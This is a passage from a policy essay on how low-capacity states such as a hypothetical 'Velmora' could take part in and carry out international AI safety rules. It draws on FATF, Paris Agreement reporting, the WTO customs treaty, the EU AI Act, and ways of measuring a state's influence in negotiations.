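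This kind of pressure can do harm. A small ministry may move its best people onto the FATF's plan and neglect more urgent work. In October 2024, the FATF changed its criteria so that it would seldom list the least developed countries. Governments can also misuse the rules. Before Uganda's 2021 election, the authorities froze the bank accounts of civil society groups on suspicion of financing terrorism. A law that lets officials switch off any AI system they consider unsafe could be abused in a similar way, so it should require a judge to review each order within days.

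### Missing climate reports

Under the Paris Agreement, governments are supposed to report every two years on their emissions and progress towards their climate plans. The first reports were due by 31 December 2024. Only 88 of 195 parties met that deadline, according to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Commonwealth Countries' First Biennial Transparency Reports Review* (2026).

Many more have reported since. The LDCs and small island states may submit the information at their discretion, so a missing report from one of them isn't a breach, and the UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026) counts them separately. By 10 July 2026, 105 of the 119 parties with a firm duty had met it in full. Of the other 75, only 28 had sent a report.

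The Paris Agreement's compliance committee can write to governments and offer advice, but it can't punish them. In 2025 it opened 208 cases over missing reports and climate plans, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). Many governments then submitted the missing documents, but 12 that still had documents missing had not answered any of the committee's letters by July. The second round of reports is due on 31 December 2026, before many governments have finished the first.

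Governments mostly blame a lack of people. The UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) summarizes their views. Many said they depended on a few trained experts and on foreign consultants for the technical work. When an expert left, they lost much of the knowledge. Funding came project by project and often late. Island states said the reporting software suited larger countries with higher emissions, so they wasted time fitting their own data into it.

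The complaints about budgets are specific and come from many places, though a government that is late has an obvious reason to make them. There are exceptions, such as Guyana, which was the second country in the world to submit a report. Mauritius managed with only five months to prepare, which the Commonwealth Secretariat credits to good planning. Grenada lost time because its institutions were slow to coordinate, a problem that money alone would not have solved.

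### Telling "can't" from "won't"

A state may fail to apply a rule because it lacks the people, money or equipment. Or it may have the means but not regard the rule as its own, perhaps because others wrote it. Development specialists call this second problem a lack of ownership. The two problems can look identical from outside. Walter points out that a government may claim it is unable to comply when it is unwilling, or deliberately underfund an agency. The table lists some possible ways to tell the two problems apart.

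| Evidence | Suggests lack of capacity | Suggests lack of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Trained staff and money arrive | Compliance improves | Little changes |
| Somebody threatens a penalty but offers no help | Little changes | Compliance improves quickly |
| Some duties slip and others don't | The technically hard ones slip | The ones that cost powerful firms money slip |
| The same office has other work | That is late too | That is on time |
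| Similar states helped to write the rule | They comply no better | They comply better |

None of these tests is conclusive. For example, donors often send advisers to countries on the grey list, so the advisers' help may explain a quick improvement as much as the threat does.

The last test matters most for the claim that states will carry out AI rules more willingly if they helped shape them. The evidence here doesn't support a strong version of that claim, since helping to draft rules is evidently not enough to secure compliance. Small islands influenced the Paris Agreement more than almost any other group of weak states, yet most of the countries with discretion over their reports, many of them islands, hadn't sent one by July. American firms broke money-laundering rules that their government had helped write. Taking part could still help, but showing that would require comparing states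 of similar capacity that did and did not take part.

When a government doesn't meet a duty under AI safety rules, outsiders should consider what the duty requires before assuming a reason. They should suspect a lack of interest if it doesn't answer a test email, but if it doesn't test models in its own language, they should first ask whether it has anyone who could.

### Letting each country set its own timetable

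The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, the customs treaty that governments concluded in 2013, takes a different approach. It has been in force since 2017 and contains some three dozen measures, such as publishing import rules and releasing goods faster. Rich members had to apply them all from the start. Each developing country sorts them into three categories:

- **Category A:** duties it meets when the treaty takes effect, or a year later if it is an LDC.
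- **Category B:** duties it will meet later, by a date it chooses.
- **Category C:** duties it will meet only after a delay and with outside help.

A country that can't meet a date can ask for an extension or move an obligation from Category B to Category C. LDCs are also protected from WTO disputes over a Category B or C obligation for eight years after they begin to apply it. According to Freight News' *Members discuss proposals under 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026), the agreement was the first at the WTO in which developing countries set their own schedules.

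Freight News' *Members advance work on 2026 review of Trade Facilitation Agreement* (2026) reports that 162 of the WTO's 166 members had ratified the treaty by February 2026. The official implementation rate reached 89% in June. In an earlier count, the WTO's *Implementation commitments by grouping (developed, developing and LDC Members)* (2025), the rate was 100% for developed members, 86% for developing members and 54.8% for least-developed countries.

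These percentages overstate what has happened at the borders. The WTO's database counts a measure as implemented once its date passes, even if the country has formally said it isn't ready. UNCTAD compared the database with detailed assessments of 26 developing countries. In 77% of cases, which would fit 20 of the 26 countries, the country had done less than the database showed. In 12%, which would fit three countries, it had done more. The reforms are still real. In a separate survey, for which the UN asks for documents and has other officials review the answers, implementation worldwide was 71% in 2025, up from 58% in 2019.

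The other weakness is that no particular donor has to pay for the duties a country puts in Category C. By February 2026 members had asked for 364 extensions, three-quarters of them for Category C. The treaty has its own small aid fund for countries that can't find a donor. The WTO's *Trade Facilitation Agreement Facility (TFAF) Annual Report 2025* (2026) states that this fund had received no new contributions for four years and could no longer pay for grants. Since 2019 the fund had helped 51 countries look for donors, and 12 of them had found one for at least some of their needs.

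The treaty has still had some benefits. UNCTAD cites an estimate by UN economists that it has reduced trade costs by 1.5 to 4% on average. In Kenya, cargo now spends three to four days in port instead of about 11. UNCTAD's *Trade facilitation reforms are moving forward, but weak monitoring could slow progress* (2026) credits this improvement to a working group of Kenya's national committee, which the treaty requires.

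Most of the duties that Velmora would postpone protect its own citizens. A safety campaigner could still object to giving it extra time, on the grounds that AI rules can't wait for each country to feel ready. That objection is strong for a state with frontier developers, whose failures could harm everybody, but much weaker for Velmora.

### Using the rules against someone else

States also need officials who can hold other states to their obligations. Busch, Reinhardt and Shaffer (2009), in *Does Legal Capacity Matter?*, surveyed WTO members about their staff and their experience of trade law. They compared the answers with disputes over anti-dumping duties, the extra tariffs that governments put on imports they consider unfairly cheap. Members with more legal capacity were more likely to challenge such duties at the WTO. They were also less likely to face them, perhaps because other governments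 prefer to target members that won't challenge them.

The survey can't fully separate cause from effect, because a country that expects disputes has a reason to hire trade lawyers. Outside lawyers, such as those at the Advisory Centre on WTO Law, can partly make up for a shortage of trade lawyers at home, but someone in the country must first notice that another government has broken a rule.

The same would be true of an AI agreement. If Velmora never complains when a developer sends it a warning late, no late warnings will be on record, and negotiators may conclude that the rule works well. One official who logs each incident and writes a polite letter about every missed deadline might improve the developers' behaviour without going to court.

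### What the EU's AI Act does for people elsewhere

The EU's AI Act covers any company that sells an AI system or a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is. It also covers companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output. The developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a general-purpose model and restrict its sale in the EU. Since then it has also been able to fine the model's developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

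People in Velmora benefit if the developer sells the same model everywhere, because a safeguard it adds for Europe then protects them too. But the developer may sell a different version outside Europe, and a Commission order to withdraw a model would apply only in the EU. The Act's bans also apply only there, so a European company may sell a system abroad that it can't sell at home. Incident reports go to European authorities, which have no duty to pass them on to Velmora.

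Velmora could make better use of two provisions of the Act. Anyone who believes a company has broken the Act may complain to a national authority in the EU, and the text doesn't limit this to European residents. The authority must take the complaint into account but won't award compensation. The Act also lets European regulators share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a confidentiality agreement with them. Such an agreement could get Velmora some of the warnings it wants, and would take a lawyer a few months, while multilateral talks would take several years.

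Copying the whole Act, which depends on accredited testing bodies, detailed technical standards, a supervisory authority in every member state and a central AI Office with more than a hundred staff, would be a mistake. If Velmora passed the same text, five people would have to do all that work, and a developer facing a large fine could leave.

The African bills that Okolo and Raji examined are not straightforward copies of the Act. Nigeria's bill requires risk assessments but omits the Act's central idea, sorting systems by level of risk. Kenya's would create a professional society and licences for AI and robotics. Critics say it lacks effective means of enforcement, which suggests that home-grown laws can share this weakness with borrowed ones.

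A small state could rely on the EU's decisions about products instead of copying the text of its law. Many small medicines regulators already accept a drug largely because a bigger agency has approved it. Similarly, Velmora could require companies that sell AI to public bodies to show that the same version of the product meets European rules. That would cost little, but Velmora would still have to check whether the product is safe when used in Velmoran.

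### Could weak states become havens?

Strict rules in some countries might push dangerous AI work into others. Chesterman notes that companies are likely to look for more permissive jurisdictions, and there are many examples in shipping and offshore finance. If he is right, a few poorly governed states could undermine an agreement that everyone else obeys.

Frontier training is hard to move to a low-capacity state. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26 computing operations. If one chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and a developer achieves 40% of that in practice, a training run of that size would take about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly $1 billion, and with cooling they might draw 45 megawatts. The whole grid of a small low-income country may supply only 100 or 200 megawatts, and not reliably. The chips also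 come from only a few suppliers, and the American government restricts exports of the best chips.

This makes a secret frontier laboratory in Velmora very unlikely, but it doesn't refute the argument. A company could register in a permissive state and rent chips elsewhere, though the government of the country where the chips are could still stop it. A rich, well-organised country with cheap energy and few rules could also attract large data centres. That would be a policy choice, and training Velmora's officials would not change it. Better methods of training AI models will also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given level of ability.

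Weak government is a more serious problem when the operation is small. Someone who wants to strip the safeguards from an open model and sell access to it may need only one server and a police force that won't investigate. Criminal groups already run large online fraud compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime has reported that they use AI for tasks such as faking faces and voices. Inspecting data centres for frontier training would therefore be a poor use of Velmora's engineers. Their office would help other countries more by answering quickly when foreign police ask about a server.

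### Sorting six duties

Suppose an AI safety agreement takes effect in 2028 and copies the customs treaty's three categories. Velmora, treated here as a low-income country, might sort its duties as follows. The staff and cost figures are illustrative and based on a cost of $40,000 a year for each full-time post at home, with the remaining money spent on items such as translators, computing and outside lawyers.

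| Duty | Category | Start | Posts | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run a contact point for incidents | A | 2028 | 0.5 | $25,000 |
| Put safety clauses in public AI contracts | A | 2028 | 0.5 | $25,000 |
| Keep a register of large data centres | B | 2029 | 0.5 | $30,000 |
| Supervise AI in payments, hospitals and elections | B | 2030 | 1.5 | $80,000 |
| Test models in Velmoran before public bodies use them | C | 2031, after help | 3 | $250,000 |
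| Investigate serious incidents that involve foreign developers | C | 2032, after help | 2 | $250,000 |
| Total | | | 8 | $660,000 |

The first four duties require three of the office's five staff and $160,000 a year. The other two staff have to cover holidays, parliamentary questions and foreign meetings, so the office can't take on either Category C duty without help. The contact point is in Category A only because the emergency team already has a night rota. Supervision has to wait until 2030 because parliament must first pass a law and the central bank wants time to train its inspectors.

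Language testing required by law costs much more than the small university study that Velmora could do in a week, because it has to cover every product and every major update, and the results have to withstand legal challenges from suppliers. A regional centre that tested several languages could reduce the cost, provided each government kept control of the tests in its own language.

Velmora could not carry out the last duty with money alone, because its investigator needs records that the developer keeps abroad, and the developer's home government must agree to help obtain them. Customs reform doesn't raise the same problem, since a country can usually speed up its own port without another state's permission. An AI agreement should therefore let a state make a Category C duty conditional on legal cooperation as well as aid, and name the government that has to provide that cooperation.

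Unlike the customs treaty, the agreement should also count a duty as done only when somebody has tested it, for example by sending the contact point a message on a Sunday night. If no donor has come forward by 2031, Velmora should report that language testing hasn't started. Passing a testing law that year would improve its official score, but the hospitals would still be using untested models.

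## Judging whether participation was real

Suppose governments reach an AI safety agreement and its sponsors announce that 150 states, including Velmora, helped write it. Velmora's parliament could reasonably ask which words its delegation changed. A country has influenced a text if the text would have been different had the country not taken part. That is hard to prove, so organisers tend to report attendance instead.

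Attendance figures don't show whether participants changed anything, and sources can disagree on them even for the same event. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a transcript from July 2026, an organiser lists more than 4,000 participants, over 1,500 written submissions and 24 side events, and adds, "this is what we call inclusive". The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 participants from over 100 countries. The larger figure may count registrations and the smaller the people who came.

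### Three grounds for legitimacy

Influence matters partly because the legitimacy of the rules may depend on it. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to make rules, and in the sociological sense if people believe it has that right. A forum can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. Velasco and colleagues combine the two when they define a summit's legitimacy as its "broadly recognized fairness, representativeness, and authority".

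Claims to legitimacy commonly rest on three grounds. The first is fair procedure, meaning that the people or states affected could take part on decent terms. The second is good results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called these two input and output legitimacy. The third is consent, the traditional basis of treaty law, under which a state has to keep only the promises it made.

Each ground has a weakness. A fair procedure can produce a useless text. Good results take years to appear, and the rule-makers usually choose how to measure them. Consent means less when refusal would have been ruinous, as for the poor countries that had to accept the patent rules to join the World Trade Organization. Consent can also be short-lived. EJIL: Talk! notes that the General Assembly created the UN Dialogue and the scientific panel on AI in the same resolution, which it adopted by consensus. The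 following February, the United States voted against the panel's members.

If five governments wrote a good rule on incident warnings without consulting anyone else, Velmora would benefit from it without having consented or had a fair hearing. Its cabinet might reasonably accept that for a rule that only gives it information, but it should be much less willing to do so for a rule on what Velmora may switch off in its own hospitals.

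### Equal or sufficient opportunity

Luke Tomlinson's *Procedural Justice in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2015) sets out a demanding test of fair procedure. Klöck and colleagues, who build on his account, say the test rests on political equality and has two principles.

The first test is equal status. Every party has the formal right to submit proposals and block a decision, but Tomlinson also wants delegates to treat each other with equal respect. A chair who pays less attention to small delegations than to large ones would fail this test without breaking a rule.

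The second is equal opportunity to influence decisions, where influence means control over the outcome. Tomlinson argues that money, staff and knowledge matter because they enable a delegation to form opinions, make judgements and argue for its interests. A ministry with a travel grant still lacks that capability if it has nobody who can interpret a model evaluation.

Klöck and colleagues think this asks too much when countries differ in size as much as Malta and Brazil. The same problem would arise in AI talks, where equal influence for Velmora and India would give each of Velmora's two million people as much weight as about 700 Indians. Klöck and colleagues therefore ask for a sufficient opportunity to influence decisions, which they also consider more realistic. One version would require a state to have influence over at least the decisions that may affect its autonomy. They distinguish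 this from a chance to speak, which is only symbolic if a delegation can't follow the talks or intervene at the crucial moment.

Tomlinson's supporters could reply that states, not individuals, take on the duties in a treaty, so states are the right units to treat equally. They could also object that a sufficiency test sets no limit on the strongest participants. Velmora might have enough delegates for every meeting and still face a government with two hundred delegates, plus the companies that built the models.

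The weaker standard is the better one for AI safety, mainly because an outsider can check whether a state met it. But Klöck and colleagues deliberately leave economic and geopolitical power out of it, and that power is even harder to redistribute than delegates. A full delegation of 15 would not have protected a government from the visa and port threats made before the 2025 shipping vote. Any test of sufficient opportunity should therefore also cover whether a delegate could vote without fear of punishment.

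### Does taking part change the result?

Florian Weiler looked for the characteristics of countries that bargained successfully in *Determinants of Bargaining Success in the Climate Change Negotiations* (2012). Martinez, Hansen and colleagues report in *Delegation size and equity in climate negotiations* (2019) that delegation size was not a statistically significant predictor of success even when Weiler left GDP out of the analysis. Richer countries tended to send more people, so leaving GDP out should have made size look more important than it was by including some of the effect of wealth.

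This is evidence against simply counting delegates, but it doesn't show that delegation size has no effect. Bargaining success is hard to measure. Researchers commonly compare what a country wanted with what the talks produced. By that measure, a country that wanted what everyone else wanted will look successful even if it did nothing, and one that prevented a much worse text may look like a failure.

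More recent attendance figures offer another test. Martinez and colleagues found that from 2000 to 2009 average delegation size rose with each income group, from the poorest countries to the richest. The pattern then broke down. Excluding host countries, low-income countries supplied an average of 8% of the 50 largest delegations in 2000–2014 and 22% in 2015–2018, while the share from high-income countries fell from 54% to 30%.

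Martinez and colleagues call this a natural experiment. If larger delegations bring influence, poor countries should have done better after 2015. Nobody has shown that they did, and the 2024 finance deal in Baku doesn't suggest a dramatic improvement, though smaller delegations might have got even less. Some of the extra delegates may also have been campaigners or lobbyists. Martinez and colleagues suggest that once a delegation is big enough to get through the all-night sessions, its members' skill may matter more than their number.

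Danielle Falzon's *The Ideal Delegation* (2023) helps explain how a country can attend negotiations but have little influence on them. Falzon observed the climate talks and interviewed negotiators. She argues that the talks are organised around an ideal delegation, which is large, expert and at ease in English. Rich countries come close to this ideal, so the ordinary way of working favours them even though every state has the same formal rights. Klöck and colleagues, citing Falzon, say that many countries couldn't attend some sessions without the UN's travel fund.

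Interviews and observation can show how exclusion works, but not how fairer talks would have changed the final text. Still, Falzon's account fits Weiler's result. If a ministry adds ten people who can't follow the technical English, its delegation is larger but no closer to the ideal.

### Does inclusion make the public accept the rules?

Survey experiments can test whether fair procedures lead people to see an institution as legitimate. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different description of an international body, and compare the groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers probably comes from the descriptions.

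In *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019), Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg tested what affects people's views of the legitimacy of economic, security and climate bodies. They did this in four countries in different parts of the world, varying how democratic, expert or fair a body was, both in how it made decisions and in what it achieved. Procedure and performance both affected people's views, so good results didn't make the process irrelevant.

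In *Effects of Civil Society Involvement on Popular Legitimacy of Global Environmental Governance* (2013), Thomas Bernauer and Robert Gampfer found that involving civil society groups made people view environmental talks as more legitimate. This supports the case for inclusion, but the finding may not apply to poor states, whose role in talks differs from that of campaign groups.

People in these experiments read a plain statement about how a body works, but outside a survey, few citizens ever learn who attended a drafting group. Approval in a survey doesn't make a ministry apply a rule, either. And if a description of an inclusive process is enough to raise approval, organisers can gain public acceptance for a process that only looks inclusive. Surveys can't show whether participation was real, so someone has to examine the records.

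### The case for small clubs, and the replies

Some AI safety specialists would answer that wide participation is the wrong goal for the most dangerous systems. They have four main arguments:

- **Speed.** A small group can agree before the technology changes. The Paris Call of November 2026 came out on the day of the meeting.
- **Secrecy.** A test for help with biological weapons could itself help somebody make one. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute wants evaluators to share as much as possible but to withhold sensitive datasets and methods of defeating safeguards.
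- **Technical competence.** Few governments have staff who can judge a frontier evaluation.
- **Control over developers.** A handful of states can give orders to the companies, and an agreement without those states would restrain very little.

Velasco and colleagues use some of these arguments in their plan to split the AI summits into two tracks. They name 16 possible members of the core group on advanced AI, including the EU. None is in Africa or Latin America, and even Kenya is left out, though it belongs to the network of AI safety institutes. They reason that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with wider AI questions.

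The argument about control is the strongest, because no procedure in New York can give Velmora authority over a laboratory in California. The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds. The safety institutes' network has only ten members, yet it took about 20 months from its launch in November 2024 to issue its first best-practice guidance. The need for secrecy justifies hiding the contents of a dangerous test, but not who decided which languages to cover.

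Countries left out of rule-making also bear the risks. The China-led World Internet Conference complains that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens and "hardly have an impact on substantive decision-making". It gives no figure for the burden, and China has an interest in making the complaint, but Pakistan raised a similar worry when it warned about gatekeeping in September 2026. Jahangir and Hendrix found that the non-Western governments that spoke that week commonly demanded a greater role in shaping AI rules.

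Another reply is that states don't keep rules they never agreed to. The evidence on enforcement supports this only modestly. The argument also matters less for duties on developers than for duties that need every country's help, such as tracing a criminal's server.

Defenders of clubs often promise to let others in later, and this has worked before. About two dozen governments and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer in 1987, and the treaty, which Chesterman calls arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history, eventually became universal. But China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries comply. They could bargain because their future production of the banned chemicals would have wrecked the treaty. Velmora couldn't make that threat, so before the club began its work, it would need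 a written promise about opening membership.

Velasco and colleagues propose periodically reviewing the criteria for joining the core group. That would help only if outsiders knew the criteria and could meet them. A requirement to have jurisdiction over a frontier developer, for example, would permanently exclude nearly every country.

### Designs between a club and a universal forum

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) scores 15 AI instruments and institutions on breadth of membership, from 0 for a club to 1 for a universal body. The British summit of 2023 gets 0.60, the Seoul summit 0.55 and a statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies 0.40. China's Global AI Governance Initiative gets 1.00, although one government issued it. A text can therefore be open to every country even if only one wrote it, and a breadth score doesn't distinguish such a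 text from one that many countries drafted.

One compromise is to invite guests, as France did when it hosted the G7 in 2026. According to Brookings, France involved Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea throughout the discussions. The topics included sharing information on incidents, one of Velmora's main concerns. But the host chooses the guests, and next year's host may choose others.

A second option is for a group of countries to settle the basic rules and then admit others. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, did this with its work on corporate tax avoidance. In 2016 it invited other countries to join on an equal footing, but the OECD and the G20 had made several of the important decisions the year before, and the new members had to accept the resulting minimum standards. Many African governments remained dissatisfied, and in 2023 the UN General Assembly voted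 to begin work on a separate UN tax convention.

A better process would have a club write the draft and a universal body review it while the wording can still change. UK AISI reports that the safety institutes' network will next work on further best practices, particularly for AI agents. The network could, for example, send a draft to the second UN Dialogue in May 2027, leave out any dangerous technical details, and allow 60 days for comments. It would then publish each comment with a reason for accepting or rejecting it.

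Such a review would give states like Velmora a say without asking them to staff the drafting group. It would also slow the work down, and the network could reject every comment. To prevent such rejections, the universal body could be allowed to send back any clause that creates duties for non-members, while the network keeps the final decision on how to run a test. Frontier states would probably resist even this limited power, but they would then at least have to explain why non-members should follow a clause that those states had no chance to change.

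### Six things to count

The scorecard below can help a parliament, journalist or donor judge one state's part in a negotiation.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Sessions with a delegate in the room, including drafting groups | The delegate may have had no instructions |
| Speaking time | Minutes, and whether anyone replied | A coalition's coordinator may speak for a silent member |
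| Proposals made | Requests precise enough to paste into a draft | A donor or an ally may have written them |
| Proposals surviving | Parts of each request in the final text | Other states may have asked for the same thing |
| Funding of attendance | Who paid, and for how many sessions | A paid ticket doesn't prove that the funder gave orders |
| Later compliance | Whether the state applies the rule | States sometimes ignore rules they helped to write |

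Adding these measures together would be a mistake, because a delegation that spoke for two minutes and got a deadline into the text had more influence than one that spoke for an hour and changed nothing. The fourth measure deserves the most weight, and the others mostly help to explain it. For instance, if a state made no proposals, the problem probably began within its own government, but if it made ten good ones and none reached the final text, there is reason to examine the forum.

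The World Internet Conference instead proposes continuously assessing countries' participation and linking the results to their international reputation, partly to discourage withdrawals. That could restrain a powerful state that abandons its promises, but it would punish Velmora's government for having only one AI official. A fair assessment would also grade the organisers, for example on how early they circulated the draft.

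### Following one sentence through the drafts

To find out whether a proposal survived, a researcher should split it into parts, then collect every dated draft and check which parts remain. Velmora's request on incidents has five parts: a binding duty, a named recipient, coverage for states that haven't signed, a 72-hour deadline, and serious incidents as the subject. The drafts in this example are invented.

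| Version | Wording | Parts left |
|---|---|---|
| Velmora's proposal, March | Developers shall notify the emergency team of any affected state, party or not, of a serious incident within 72 hours | 5 |
| Chair's draft, May | Developers shall notify the emergency team of any affected party of a serious incident within 72 hours | 4 |
| Closed meeting, June | Developers shall notify the emergency team of any affected party of a serious incident without undue delay | 3 |
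| Final text, July | Parties encourage developers to share information on serious incidents | 1 |

The full series of drafts shows that Velmora lost nearly everything it wanted, and when it did. The chair's draft removed cover for non-members before most delegations had commented, and the deadline was removed in a meeting that Velmora may not have attended. Someone who read only the first and last versions might instead report that Velmora had put serious incidents into the agreement.

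The researcher then has to check who else wanted the part that survived. The Finnish-Norwegian call already asks governments to share reports of serious incidents, so the same idea in a later agreement would be weak evidence of Velmora's influence. A provision covering non-members would be better evidence, since fewer governments have a reason to ask for one.

Interviews can fill some of the gaps. Velmora's own delegate has an obvious reason to exaggerate, so the chair and the delegates who opposed the clause are more useful witnesses. They may also remember influence that left no written trace. If Velmora privately persuaded the chair to drop a harmful sentence before the first draft, comparing the texts will not reveal it.

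### The card applied to three AI processes

Public records allow only a partial score for the UN Dialogue, the Finnish-Norwegian call and the safety institutes' network. The table focuses on what low-capacity states did in each.

| Measure | UN Dialogue, July 2026 | Finnish-Norwegian call | Safety institutes' network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 163 delegations, in CADE's count | Kenya and South Africa signed; no least developed country did | Kenya is the only African member |
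| Speaking time | Countable from transcripts | Unknown | Unknown |
| Proposals made | Countable from posted statements | Unknown | Mostly unknown |
| Proposals surviving | Capacity-building, in general terms; no duty to report incidents | Unknown, because the public has only the final text | Kenya's Kiswahili findings; nothing traceable in the general guidance |
| Funding of attendance | Some donors named, but no full account of whom they paid for | Unknown | Unknown |
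| Later compliance | No duties to comply with | No binding duties; too early to judge | Voluntary guidance; too early to judge |

The UN Dialogue has by far the best records. The United Nations publishes automatic transcripts that give the start and end time of each line, so a student could add up each country's speaking time, though the transcripts are not official records. The UN timetable gave the first governmental plenary two hours, enough for 40 of the 163 delegations to speak at three minutes each. Others could sign up in advance to speak in the thematic discussions, and civil society groups have asked for a way for people who don't get to speak to contribute. "Dialogues are not concurrent monologues," as EJIL: Talk! put it, and the transcripts would also show whether anyone responded to what a small state said.

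States had other ways to take part. According to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*, governments and other participants could apply to co-chair a thematic discussion, which was worth more than giving a three-minute speech. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Advancing transregional partnerships in challenging times* reports that the organisers also circulated an early draft of the themes and structure, which member states received well. Comparing that draft with the later programme would show what the consultations changed.

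It is much harder to trace how the statements shaped the 18-page summary that the co-chairs released in September. The day after the Dialogue, 180 people met in Geneva to discuss AI governance. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) records complaints from the discussion groups there that the UN process was unclear about how contributions shaped the outcome, and describes "a clear distance between participation and agency". Only 19 of the 180 were government representatives, so this is chiefly the view of campaigners, academics and companies. A ministry can test this view by checking whether its own request appears in the summary.

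The available evidence suggests that the Dialogue gave low-capacity states a real opportunity to speak and some influence over general principles, but little influence over specific safety rules, partly because it had no mandate to negotiate any.

The Finnish-Norwegian call is the least documented. In the version published by the President of Finland, the signatories ask governments to ensure that every region has scientific expertise and evaluators it can trust. Kenya or South Africa may have insisted on that point before signing, or the Nordic drafters may have included it to attract them. Earlier drafts or a candid email would settle the question. Until someone releases them, the signatures show only that the presidents of Kenya and South Africa were willing to support the final text.

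The network's record is uneven. Kenya's work on Kiswahili for one of its tests can be traced because Kenyan staff put their names to a chapter. However, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names Singapore, Japan and Britain as the leaders of that test.

The network's general guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published under its new initials, NAAIMES, says it draws on members' work and points readers to British and Singaporean software. It explains how to use existing tests but not how to build new ones, which is what a university would most need to know if no test existed in its language. The omission may reflect the priorities of the better-staffed institutes, or the narrow scope of a first document. Kenya may have asked for a chapter on building tests and been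 turned down, or it may never have raised the subject. If the network published members' comments on its next draft along with the final text, Kenya's parliament could see whether Kenya had asked for such a chapter.
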